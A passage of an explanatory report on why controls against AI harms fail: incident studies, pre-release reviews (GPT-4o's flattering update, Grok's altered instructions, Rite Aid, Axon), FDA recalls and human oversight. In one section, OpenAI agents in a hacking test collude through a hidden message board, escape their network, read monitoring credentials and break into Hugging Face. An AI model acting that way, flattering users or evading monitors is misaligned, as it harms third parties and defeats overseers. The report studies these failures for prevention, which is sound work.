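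A second problem is that news reports omit details. The study counts 77.1% of incidents as non-compliant with the monitoring duty because the reports contain no evidence of monitoring. But a journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to describe the vendor's monitoring software, so its absence from the article is weak evidence that the vendor had none. The study treated similar omissions more cautiously for data protection law, putting 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents under "insufficient evidence". Yet it lists data protection impact assessments as absent in 99.6% of cases, even though these are internal documents that newspapers seldom mention.

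The monitoring duty was not yet in force, so none of the 480 incidents could have breached it, and "compliance" here means resemblance to what a future rule will require. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2027 or 2028. The rules for uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from December 2, 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, likewise gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

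Mumtaz and colleagues also found some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of their incidents, whereas Perez found that something stopped the harm in only 20% of cases. The samples differ, because only one study excluded deliberate misuse, and so do the definitions. A keyword search counts a product withdrawn a month after the damage, which the stricter rules are meant to exclude. If both figures are roughly right, organisations often withdraw a harmful system but seldom soon enough to interrupt the harm.

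Outsiders discovered 95% of the publicly known failures in the study, though the team accepts that the share across all failures is probably lower. In at least 456 cases, the organisation had no alerts, its alerts did not go off or went unnoticed, or it knew about the failure and kept quiet. The choice of control depends on which of these happened, because better detection software would help if alerts did not go off but not if the organisation already knew.

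### What organisations did afterwards

Responses to an incident could in principle show which controls the organisations thought were missing. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* sorts these responses into eight categories with 32 subcategories. Four come from the MIT taxonomy of mitigations, and the four new ones cover restrictions on a system, legal and regulatory action, financial measures such as compensation, and denial. A language model searched one news article per incident for responses and found some in 6,902 of the 9,705 entries.

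Investigations were the most common subcategory in all three source databases, appearing in 30% to 43% of the classified entries. Legal or regulatory action appeared in 34% to 45%, restrictions on the system or its use in 20% to 25%, and denial in 3% to 4%. Reports of this kind overrepresent procedural responses because lawsuits and fines are public, while retraining a model or tightening a filter happens inside the company and often goes unreported.

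The taxonomy records what the articles reported, not whether a response worked or even took place. For example, after readers found errors in AI-written articles on the technology news site CNET, the site told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to generate them, but in February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. An article from January would support a label for a restriction that barely lasted. The labels can also miss real responses. The classifier didn't apply the restriction label to either of the two CNET entries, although the parent company had paused AI-written articles. CNET had also assured readers that a human editor checked each AI-written article before publication, but it eventually corrected more than half of them.

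Individual cases are more useful than the totals for choosing a control. In five of the entries, lawyers filed briefs citing court cases that AI had invented. Judges imposed fines or ordered payments, and one firm dismissed the clerk responsible, but the articles mention no restriction on any AI tool. The penalties strengthen a procedural control by giving other lawyers a reason to check their citations, but they don't change the tools that invented the cases.

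Italy's action against ChatGPT in 2023 used a procedural control and then a technical one. After a data breach exposed users' conversations, the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI carried out the order by blocking access from Italy. The authority could withhold permission to resume until OpenAI made repairs, and the company restored the service after fixing several of the problems.

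### Six ways of causing harm

The way a harm comes about determines which controls could have prevented it. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hoffmann (2025) identifies six ways that harm comes about. Hoffmann derived them from more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database and checked them against a random sample of 200. The last column below classifies the proposed measures by kind of control.

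| Mechanism | Example | Measures that Hoffmann discusses | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that create fake nude images of real people | Legal bans | Procedural, from outside the developer |
| Misuse | Forum users gave celebrities' cloned voices hateful lines | Limits on outputs and access; adversarial testing | Filters, hard limits and pre-release review |
| Attacks on AI systems | Researchers made a Tesla's autopilot veer towards oncoming traffic | Redundancy, so that no single input decides the outcome | Technical safeguards |
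| AI failures | An Arkansas program miscalculated disabled people's hours of home care | Testing; complaints that a person reviews | Pre-release review, then human review of decisions |
| Failures of human oversight | Reviewers upheld a faulty program's accusations of cheating | Designs that suit human attention and reaction times | Human oversight, with technical support |
| Integration harm | A Starbucks scheduling program gave staff unpredictable shifts | Impact assessments before adoption | Pre-release review |

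AI failures, meaning errors, malfunctions and bias, contributed to 89 of the 200 sampled incidents, more than any other mechanism. This shows that faulty systems reached the public, but it is not evidence that testing prevents incidents. Hoffmann notes that either the existing evaluations were not good enough or developers did not carry them out properly, and the sample does not show which. In 48 other incidents, there was too little information to tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one. A filter can help in the first case but not in the second, because a developer who sells fake nudes will not install a filter against them. According to AKOS, an EU ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent was due to take effect on December 2, 2026.

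The Arkansas case shows that an AI failure can persist when the people it harms have no good way to object. The program mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, so it miscalculated care hours for more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. A technical safeguard would have needed the correct number of hours to check against, which was what the program had got wrong. Testing on past cases before adoption could have caught the fault, and so could an official with the time and authority to take the complaints seriously.

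More human review does not always prevent harm, though. A testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sat an English exam for someone else, and the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid, but staff still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled visas based on the results. The second reviewer offered little protection if both reviewers trusted the same faulty software, an example of shared-cause failure. If someone had foreseen the need for it, an automatic check that suspended the program once it flagged an implausible share of candidates might have prevented more of the harm.

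Integration harm is the hardest of the six for a technical safeguard to prevent, because the system does what its makers intended. Chicago's police adopted ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire, in 2016. Over the following six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, and officers became slower to reach people who had called 911. No single alert needed to be wrong, so a filter that checked alerts one at a time would not have prevented the delays. Someone had to compare the likely number of alerts with the number of available officers, preferably before the city switched the system on.

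## Review before release: what it caught, missed and was overruled on

A review before launch, of the kind Chicago needed for ShotSpotter, can stop a harmful system before it hurts anyone. But reviewers have to predict how a system will behave among people who haven't used it yet, and then somebody has to act on what they say. In several well-documented cases, organizations released systems despite reviewers' doubts or without a required review.

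### How a review works

A review starts with evidence, usually supplied by the developer or vendor, since few other people have access to the system yet. This can include scores on test questions, notes from people who tried the system, and results from a pilot. A committee, an outside board or a regulator judges the evidence. Somebody must also have the authority to block the release, and that person is often not the one who judged the evidence. Finally, a rule specifies which later changes need a new review. This rule is especially important for chatbots, because a developer can change a chatbot's behaviour for every user by retraining it or by editing a few sentences of its standing instructions.

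One company has described its own process in unusual detail. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how staff assessed updates to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. In about a year the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each combined many small changes that staff had often tested separately, and the combined model then went through four kinds of check:

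- fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality;
- hands-on trials by experienced staff, which the company informally called "vibe checks";
- safety tests, mostly for harm that a malicious user might do with the model, but also for its answers on topics such as suicide;
- a trial (an A/B test) that gave the new model to a small number of users and tracked their ratings, their preferences and how they used it.

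A bad result on OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch. OpenAI also tested for faults such as made-up facts and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block launches.

### GPT-4o: good scores and a bad feeling

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Before release, it had mostly done well on test questions, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but by OpenAI's account they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery. No launch test measured sycophancy either, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company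 were studying related problems. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

That approval was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and OpenAI suspects that this helped weaken the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The trial also counted such ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, so the trial was poorly suited to catching the fault that training had probably introduced. This is a shared-cause failure, because the mistake of treating users' approval as a sign of quality damaged both the model and the check on it.

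According to The Decoder, the New York Times found that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned against the release because the new version was too sycophantic. Management approved it anyway because users in the trial had come back more often. OpenAI's account is that the review missed the problem, which would make better tests the remedy. But if the review caught the problem and management overruled it, as the newspaper found, better tests might have changed nothing. In both accounts, the people who sensed trouble had no power to stop the launch.

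OpenAI noticed the fault quickly. Staff watched early use over the weekend, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of exposure could have reached many of them. Nobody knows how many people acted on the bad advice.

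The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural faults block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. It also planned an optional early trial for volunteers and said it would no longer treat any launch as small. The promise about blocking is the most significant, because testers' doubts had previously been only advisory.

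Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has since examined updates more closely. When it changed ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, it created new test sets and published the new version's safety scores beside those of the August version. The scores indicate that staff measured the change, but they can't show whether a bad score would have stopped it.

### Grok: a change that went around the review

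xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a review process for changes to the instructions of its chatbot Grok, which answers questions on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the instructions without going through it. Grok began answering questions about baseball and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that someone had circumvented its code review. It didn't say who had done this or how. The skill of the reviewers made no difference here, because they never saw the change.

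*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes an earlier problem with Grok's instructions. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had been told to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had "pushed the change because they thought it would help", and the company reversed it once users pointed it out. Apparently, one employee could alter what Grok told everyone.

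After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions so that anyone could comment on changes, add checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Its statement didn't specify whether the checks would be software that blocks unreviewed changes or just a reminder to staff, which would leave the review process as easy to evade as before.

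Less than two months later, over the July 4 weekend, xAI updated Grok's published instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On July 8, Grok made antisemitic posts in which it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Experts who spoke to Czopek thought Grok's instructions and training had probably both played a part.

xAI gave a different explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company blamed an update on July 7 to other code that fed into Grok. The update unexpectedly brought back old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and it stayed live for 16 hours. If that's right, the published file was only part of what Grok received, and a perfect review of the file would have missed the fault. If the published change was to blame,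 xAI had put it where anybody could read it, and that didn't prevent the harm. Publication helps outsiders spot a bad change, but they still need someone inside the company to withdraw it.

### Rite Aid: a pilot that nobody measured

OpenAI and xAI had reviews that could have caught the problem. In contrast, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) alleged in a court complaint that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid never tested the accuracy of its face recognition software before using it in its shops, and never asked its first vendor for test results. The software compared customers' faces with a database of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other offences, and alerted staff to any match. The first vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification, which could have prompted Rite Aid to ask about accuracy.

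Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few shops before expanding, but by the FTC's account, it didn't measure how often the software picked out the wrong person. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". The company later switched to a second vendor, again without obtaining evidence of accuracy, though by then it knew or should have known that the first vendor's software had produced many false matches.

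The errors were easy to spot. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the software sent more than 5,000 alerts to shops over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the database. A single entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops across the country. Staff called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Counting wrong matches during the pilot would have taken little effort and would probably have exposed the problem.

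A laboratory test might not have revealed Rite Aid's problem with false matches. Many of the pictures in the company's database were blurred or badly lit, contrary to its own policy, and the FTC says this made false matches more likely. A vendor testing the same software on clear photographs could have reported good results. Rite Aid also gave staff little training in judging a match, and no accuracy test before launch would have fixed that weakness in how people respond to alerts.

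A 2016 Rite Aid policy required new technology vendors to answer a set of questions, after which the chief information security officer had to evaluate their technology. The questions concerned the protection of personal data, so even a reviewer who followed them faithfully could have approved software that led to false accusations. The FTC alleges that the company often failed to vet vendors properly on data protection too.

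No court tested these allegations, because Rite Aid settled. The company told Axios (*Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban*, 2023) that it had used the technology in a "small group of stores" and had stopped more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began, but the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* refers to hundreds of stores. The settlement bans the company for five years from using face recognition for security. It also requires safeguards for any automated system that uses biometric data to track customers or flag them as security risks, and Rite Aid must stop using such a system if it can't control the risks. In effect, the FTC required the review that the company had left out, with the power to block a system.

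### Axon: an ethics board without a veto

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up a board of outside experts in 2018. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board's role was to advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products". Strictly speaking, the board was not a pre-release review, because its members judged the evidence but couldn't block anything, and Axon's executives made the decision.

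The board was well equipped to review Axon's products. Axon had promised it independence, access to information and a say at the earliest stages of new products. Members could ask engineers detailed questions and got detailed answers. They signed confidentiality agreements covering products still in development, but could speak freely once a product became public. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings, which could discourage criticism but doesn't appear to have done so. The main limitation was time, because eleven part-time members couldn't examine every product or update. They concentrated on AI under development and received only a short briefing on products such as a new Taser.

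In 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras and advised Axon to wait at least until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races and genders. Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off* records that the company agreed. Nobody can count the false matches this prevented, because the cameras never had the feature, but Rite Aid's experience with face recognition in the same period suggests there would have been some.

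Axon went against the board's advice on armed drones. Members spent more than a year studying a proposal to fit drones with Tasers. In spring 2022 they voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. They also specified the controls a pilot would need if Axon went ahead anyway. A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to station the drones in schools and other public places and link them to live surveillance cameras. The Markup (2023) reported that the board had never considered the drones as an answer to mass shootings.

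Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for a Taser drone. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had accepted being "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that this time the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had defended the drone as a way to save lives and argued that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. Axon nevertheless halted the project at about the time of the resignations, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The resignations may well have influenced that decision, but the announcement had also alarmed people outside the board, so the halt can't be credited to the resignations alone.

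Advisers can also carry out a threat to resign only once. By September 2023 Axon had bought a maker of military drones, The Markup reported. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, which the company had given up in 2019. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the ethics board, objected that Axon was proceeding without enough testing, expert vetting or public debate, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch. Biometric Update reported that Alberta's privacy commissioner believed the trial lacked the necessary approval. The board's advice had kept face recognition off the cameras for about six years, but nothing required Axon to seek advice again before adding it.

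### Do better-tested medical devices cause fewer problems?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes lists of the AI medical devices it has authorised and of the devices that manufacturers recall. These lists offer a rare chance to study hundreds of products at once rather than single cases.

The FDA can keep a device off the market, a power that Axon's board lacked, but it usually asks for limited evidence. Most AI devices go through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer has to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale but doesn't have to run a trial on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, an article from August 2026, points out that many of the older devices lacked rigorous testing themselves, so gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of comparisons.

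*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. It used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices into those with no reported clinical validation, those tested on existing patient data, and those tested in a prospective trial. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) a total of 182 times, and errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices, which suggests that many of the faults were already there when the FDA cleared the devices.

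Devices with no reported validation had odds of recall 2.8 times as high as the others (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This estimate adjusts for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's figures. That is little reason to doubt them, since the data are public and two other teams have found broadly similar recall rates.

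It is much less clear whether the missing validation *caused* the recalls. Recalls were even more strongly linked to the type of company. Devices from companies listed on a stock exchange had 5.9 times the odds of recall, and these companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press them to launch early. Another possibility is that large companies sell more units and employ more people to look for faults. A recall happens only when somebody finds a problem and acts on it, so a manufacturer that never looks for faults can have no recalls even if its devices are faulty.

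The original study also didn't separate pure software from software built into a machine. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, did so for 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled by August 2024:

| Group | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By clinical evidence** | | | |
| Clinical performance study | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
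| No such study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| **By type of product** | | | |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

On these raw figures, devices without a study were three times as likely to face a recall as devices with one. But combining software with hardware made a larger difference, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 113 recalls of 40 devices and lists a short battery life and a faulty locking mechanism among the reasons. A study of how well an algorithm reads scans would have found neither. Software problems accounted for 85 of the recalls, but these included scans that went missing or went to several patients, which a study of diagnostic accuracy could also miss.

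Ren and colleagues then estimated the effect of each factor while holding more than 30 others constant. Combining software with hardware multiplied the rate of recall by about 4.5. Missing information about clinical studies multiplied it by only 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect. For a typical imaging device that combines software and hardware and has no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without, but the uncertainty around both figures is far larger than the difference between them.

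This model may understate the value of testing, though, because it holds constant the problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. If weak testing lets those problems through and they then lead to recalls, holding them constant removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The statistical method also pulls weak estimates towards zero, which is sensible with only 43 recalled devices but makes a modest benefit hard to see. Clinical testing probably prevents some recalls, but the figure of 2.8 likely overstates how many.

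Ren and colleagues found that the most common type of problem, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices, concerned how people used them. They suggest that these problems may arise when a hospital uses a device in conditions unlike those it was originally tested in. Healthcare Brew likewise cites a March 2025 review that found that even AI programs with strong clinical data before launch "frequently" performed worse in varied real settings.

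### Which reviews changed the outcome

The power to block a release matters most when the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's testers had a vague worry, but the numbers were encouraging, and whoever made the decision was free to go with the numbers. Axon's board had no more formal power than the testers, yet it prevailed in 2019. Advisers can change an outcome, but only while executives are willing to listen, and in 2022 Axon's were not. A veto would have made the board's 8–4 vote against the pilot binding. It would also have let outside experts stop a pilot that four of them were prepared to support, which would have done harm if the pilot would have saved lives.

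The power to block a release is of little use to reviewers who have the wrong evidence. The FDA could refuse a device, but under the 510(k) route it didn't require the trials that might have given it a reason to. Testing in real conditions helps only if someone measures the relevant harm. OpenAI tried its update on real users but measured their approval. Rite Aid ran its pilot in real shops but, according to the FTC, didn't measure errors at all.

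Reviews most often neglect later changes. Grok was already in public use when an employee changed its instructions. Rite Aid replaced its vendor, and Axon replaced a narrow pilot with a plan for schools that its board had never seen. Even a good earlier review would not have covered these changes. Software that blocks unreviewed changes can help, but the July failure at xAI suggests that it has to cover all code that can alter the system's behaviour.

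Lee and colleagues propose a remedy for medical devices that would combine all three features. The FDA would grant some clearances for a limited time, and these would lapse unless the manufacturer supplied data confirming that the device worked. Manufacturers would have to keep justifying the sale of these devices, whereas at present a device stays on the market until somebody finds a reason to remove it.

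## Human oversight and the response to alarms

After a release, the people who watch a system run and those who respond to alarms are responsible for stopping it if it is harmful. To prevent harm, someone has to notice the problem, understand it, have the authority to act, choose the right action in time, and tell whoever can carry it out.

A chain of fairly reliable steps can still be unreliable. If each of the five worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only 59% of the time. Every step has failed in at least one well-documented case:

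| Step | What has to happen | A case where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Somebody sees that something is wrong | Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018 |
| Understand | They work out what it means | OpenAI's alert of June 27, 2026 |
| Have authority | They are allowed to stop it | OpenAI's testers of GPT-4o, 2025 |
| Decide in time | They choose an action that would prevent the harm, soon enough | The Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account |
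| Reach | The decision gets to whoever acts | A false gun alert in Baltimore County, 2025 |

The GPT-4o testers who reviewed a flattering model before its release had doubts about it but couldn't block it. People overseeing a running system can also lack the authority to stop it.

### The operator in the Uber car

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the operator had been streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

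NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car's operator looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

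Uber had designed the car on the assumption that the operator would be watching. If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software delayed braking for one second, in case the hazard was a false alarm and to let the operator take over. If a crash was unavoidable by then, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking because of possible radar interference. That system might have prevented the crash, and without it the distracted operator was the only backstop.

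About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators to one in its test cars, after fitting a tablet that made it easier to record unusual events. The remaining operator had to watch the road but occasionally look away to use the tablet. Uber banned phone use at the wheel and filmed its operators, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the footage. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road that evening, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Anyone who watched a few hours of video from a trip like that would have seen that the operator wasn't working as a safeguard.

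### Why attention declines when a system is usually right

The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, a decline in how well people monitor an automated system for failures, usually because it seldom has any. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants and in air traffic control, and investigators have found it in aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It is weaker in simple tasks. The NTSB concluded from the research that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

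Suppose a self-driving car makes a dangerous error on 100 of every 10,000 trips, and an alert operator catches 90 of them, leaving 10 crashes. Engineers then improve the software until it makes only 10 such errors. If the operator becomes less alert because errors are now rare, and catches only two, there will still be eight crashes. If the operator had continued to catch 90% of errors, there would have been one.

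The effect also makes incidents harder to classify. Perez classed the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck, as a case where the technology to stop the car was missing. The NTSB's findings include the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation. Both accounts can be right, since either a better sensor or a more attentive driver might have prevented the crash.

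Investigators disagree about how much of this to blame on the operator. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the NTSB's report, points out that the car had completed the test route 72 times without incident, and considers the operator's loss of vigilance inevitable. He finds it inexplicable that the NTSB named her as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors. In his view, investigators like the phrase "automation complacency" partly because it lets them place the fault in the operator's mind.

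He has a point, but it goes too far if it excuses streaming a video at the wheel. The NTSB calls this deliberate, though it does not assign legal fault. The distinction still matters for prevention, because a company that blames the operator will hire another one, who will sit through the same uneventful loops.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again and kept the factory-fitted braking on. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Somebody still has to respond to the alert, but inattention no longer goes unnoticed until a crash. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the cameras "begin" to address the problem, a judgement based on the design rather than on a measured fall in crashes.

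People who approve actions one at a time can lose attention too. GZERO Media (2026) relays an account of a US army artillery targeter who was sceptical of an AI system at first, came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as it suggested targets, with little information about why it had picked them. The account is worrying, but a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If 98 of 100 suggestions are sound, a perfect reviewer will accept 98. It is more important to know whether the reviewer catches the other two, which can be tested by planting errors among the suggestions.

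Planted errors may also help keep reviewers alert, because reviewers then see more failures. Another approach is to ask people less often. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks any action that needs extra permissions. If the action looks risky, the second model blocks it or asks the user to confirm. The user sees fewer requests and can give each one more thought, but cannot catch a dangerous action that the second model has approved.

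### OpenAI's alarms before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The models were working as agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI's technical report records four occasions, beginning in May, when staff saw signs of trouble or received an alert.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
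|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents in training runs exchanged messages through a shared software service and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this at about the time |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it |
| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the shared service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, took it offline and repaired it; testing resumed on July 7 |
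| July 8–13 | Agents found another way out and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity on internal accounts | Responders stopped the ExploitGym runs and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

On June 27, the tool raised an alert, and responders correctly traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board and moving through the network. They then misjudged what this activity meant. The report doesn't quote the on-call staff, so their reasoning is uncertain. But the agents were supposed to hack in this test, and a responder could easily have mistaken a real problem for a noisy but normal run.

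The July 5 response was much more forceful. Staff shut down the compromised service, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable parts of the software and told its developer about the flaw. But by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet realise that the message board existed, or how significant the agents' communication was. The staff who handled the June 27 alert had already linked the activity to a message board, but this information had not reached those leaders. The response therefore addressed the software flaw but not the fact that agents were cooperating to look for flaws. Testing resumed on July 7, and the next day agents began a new message board.

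It is doubtful that just stopping the run on June 27 would have prevented the attack, since OpenAI did stop and make repairs a week later and the attack still happened. A pause would have helped only if staff had used it to find out what the agents were doing together. Understanding this earlier might have been enough, and OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

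Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' role until a week after the break-in. The July 19 alert went off because agents were also attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not directly because of the Hugging Face breach. Investigators made the connection after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken even longer to find out.

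Attackers can target alarms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the agents read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An attacker who used such credentials to disable a monitor could defeat both the detection software and the people who depend on it, which would be a shared-cause failure. OpenAI now says that its controls must be independent of each other and that it should expect attacks on them.

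### Would a better monitor have been enough?

OpenAI also had monitoring that would have been more informative. It checks a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before acting, for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get round security. Until the attack, OpenAI had used it mainly to monitor staff's use of coding agents and had not extended it to research runs such as this one. OpenAI says the version it has since deployed would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

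That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans at length. But the claim was tested on an incident whose details OpenAI already knew, and it covers only the alarm, not what the security team would do after being paged. The June 27 alert arrived two weeks before the break-in, and staff let the run continue. A day's notice would have helped only if the people on call had responded differently.

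The more important change may therefore be to what happens after an alarm. OpenAI wants the monitor to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also defining who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart.

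Under the new rule, staff would need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. Believing that the agents' odd behavior was probably part of the test would not be enough. The rule would have required a pause after the June 27 alert, because responders had established that the activity was real. However, doubtful alerts will interrupt legitimate research, and staff who tire of the interruptions may become quicker to declare an alert false. How often that happens will depend heavily on how many false alarms the monitors produce.

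Human responses can also be too slow. Constantin reports that much of the damage at Hugging Face took place within 13 hours. A notification within 30 minutes and a decision within another 30 would fit easily into that time, but a faster attack could be over before the teams had finished discussing it. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers a page soon enough, which would make part of the alarm response a technical safeguard.

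### A flagged account and a decision not to call the police

In the OpenAI case, staff misjudged what they were seeing. With the teenager who later carried out a deadly school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the company understood enough to act. It flagged and banned the teenager's ChatGPT account but did not alert the police, and the ban could not protect anyone outside its service. According to The Yeshiva World's *OPENAI SUED*, the company's safety systems had identified disturbing activity on the account months before the attack.

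In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The suit, filed in California, also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. It alleges that Altman apologised publicly but that the company never delivered the safety reforms it had promised (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). No court has ruled on these claims.

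The ban was a hard limit on what the account could do. It could stop the user from getting help from that account, but it could not take away a weapon or send anyone to the teenager's home. Only people outside the company could do that, and they didn't know there was a reason to. Better detection software would not have solved this problem, because detection had already succeeded.

A call to the police might not have prevented the shooting. They would still have had to judge the warning credible, find the teenager and have legal grounds to intervene. It is also hard to decide where the threshold for calling should be, because a company with hundreds of millions of users will flag many people who write violent things and never hurt anyone. To judge whether OpenAI's threshold was too high, an outsider would need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming at the time and what became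 of the people behind them, which a lawsuit about one account may not reveal.

### A cancelled alert that still brought the police

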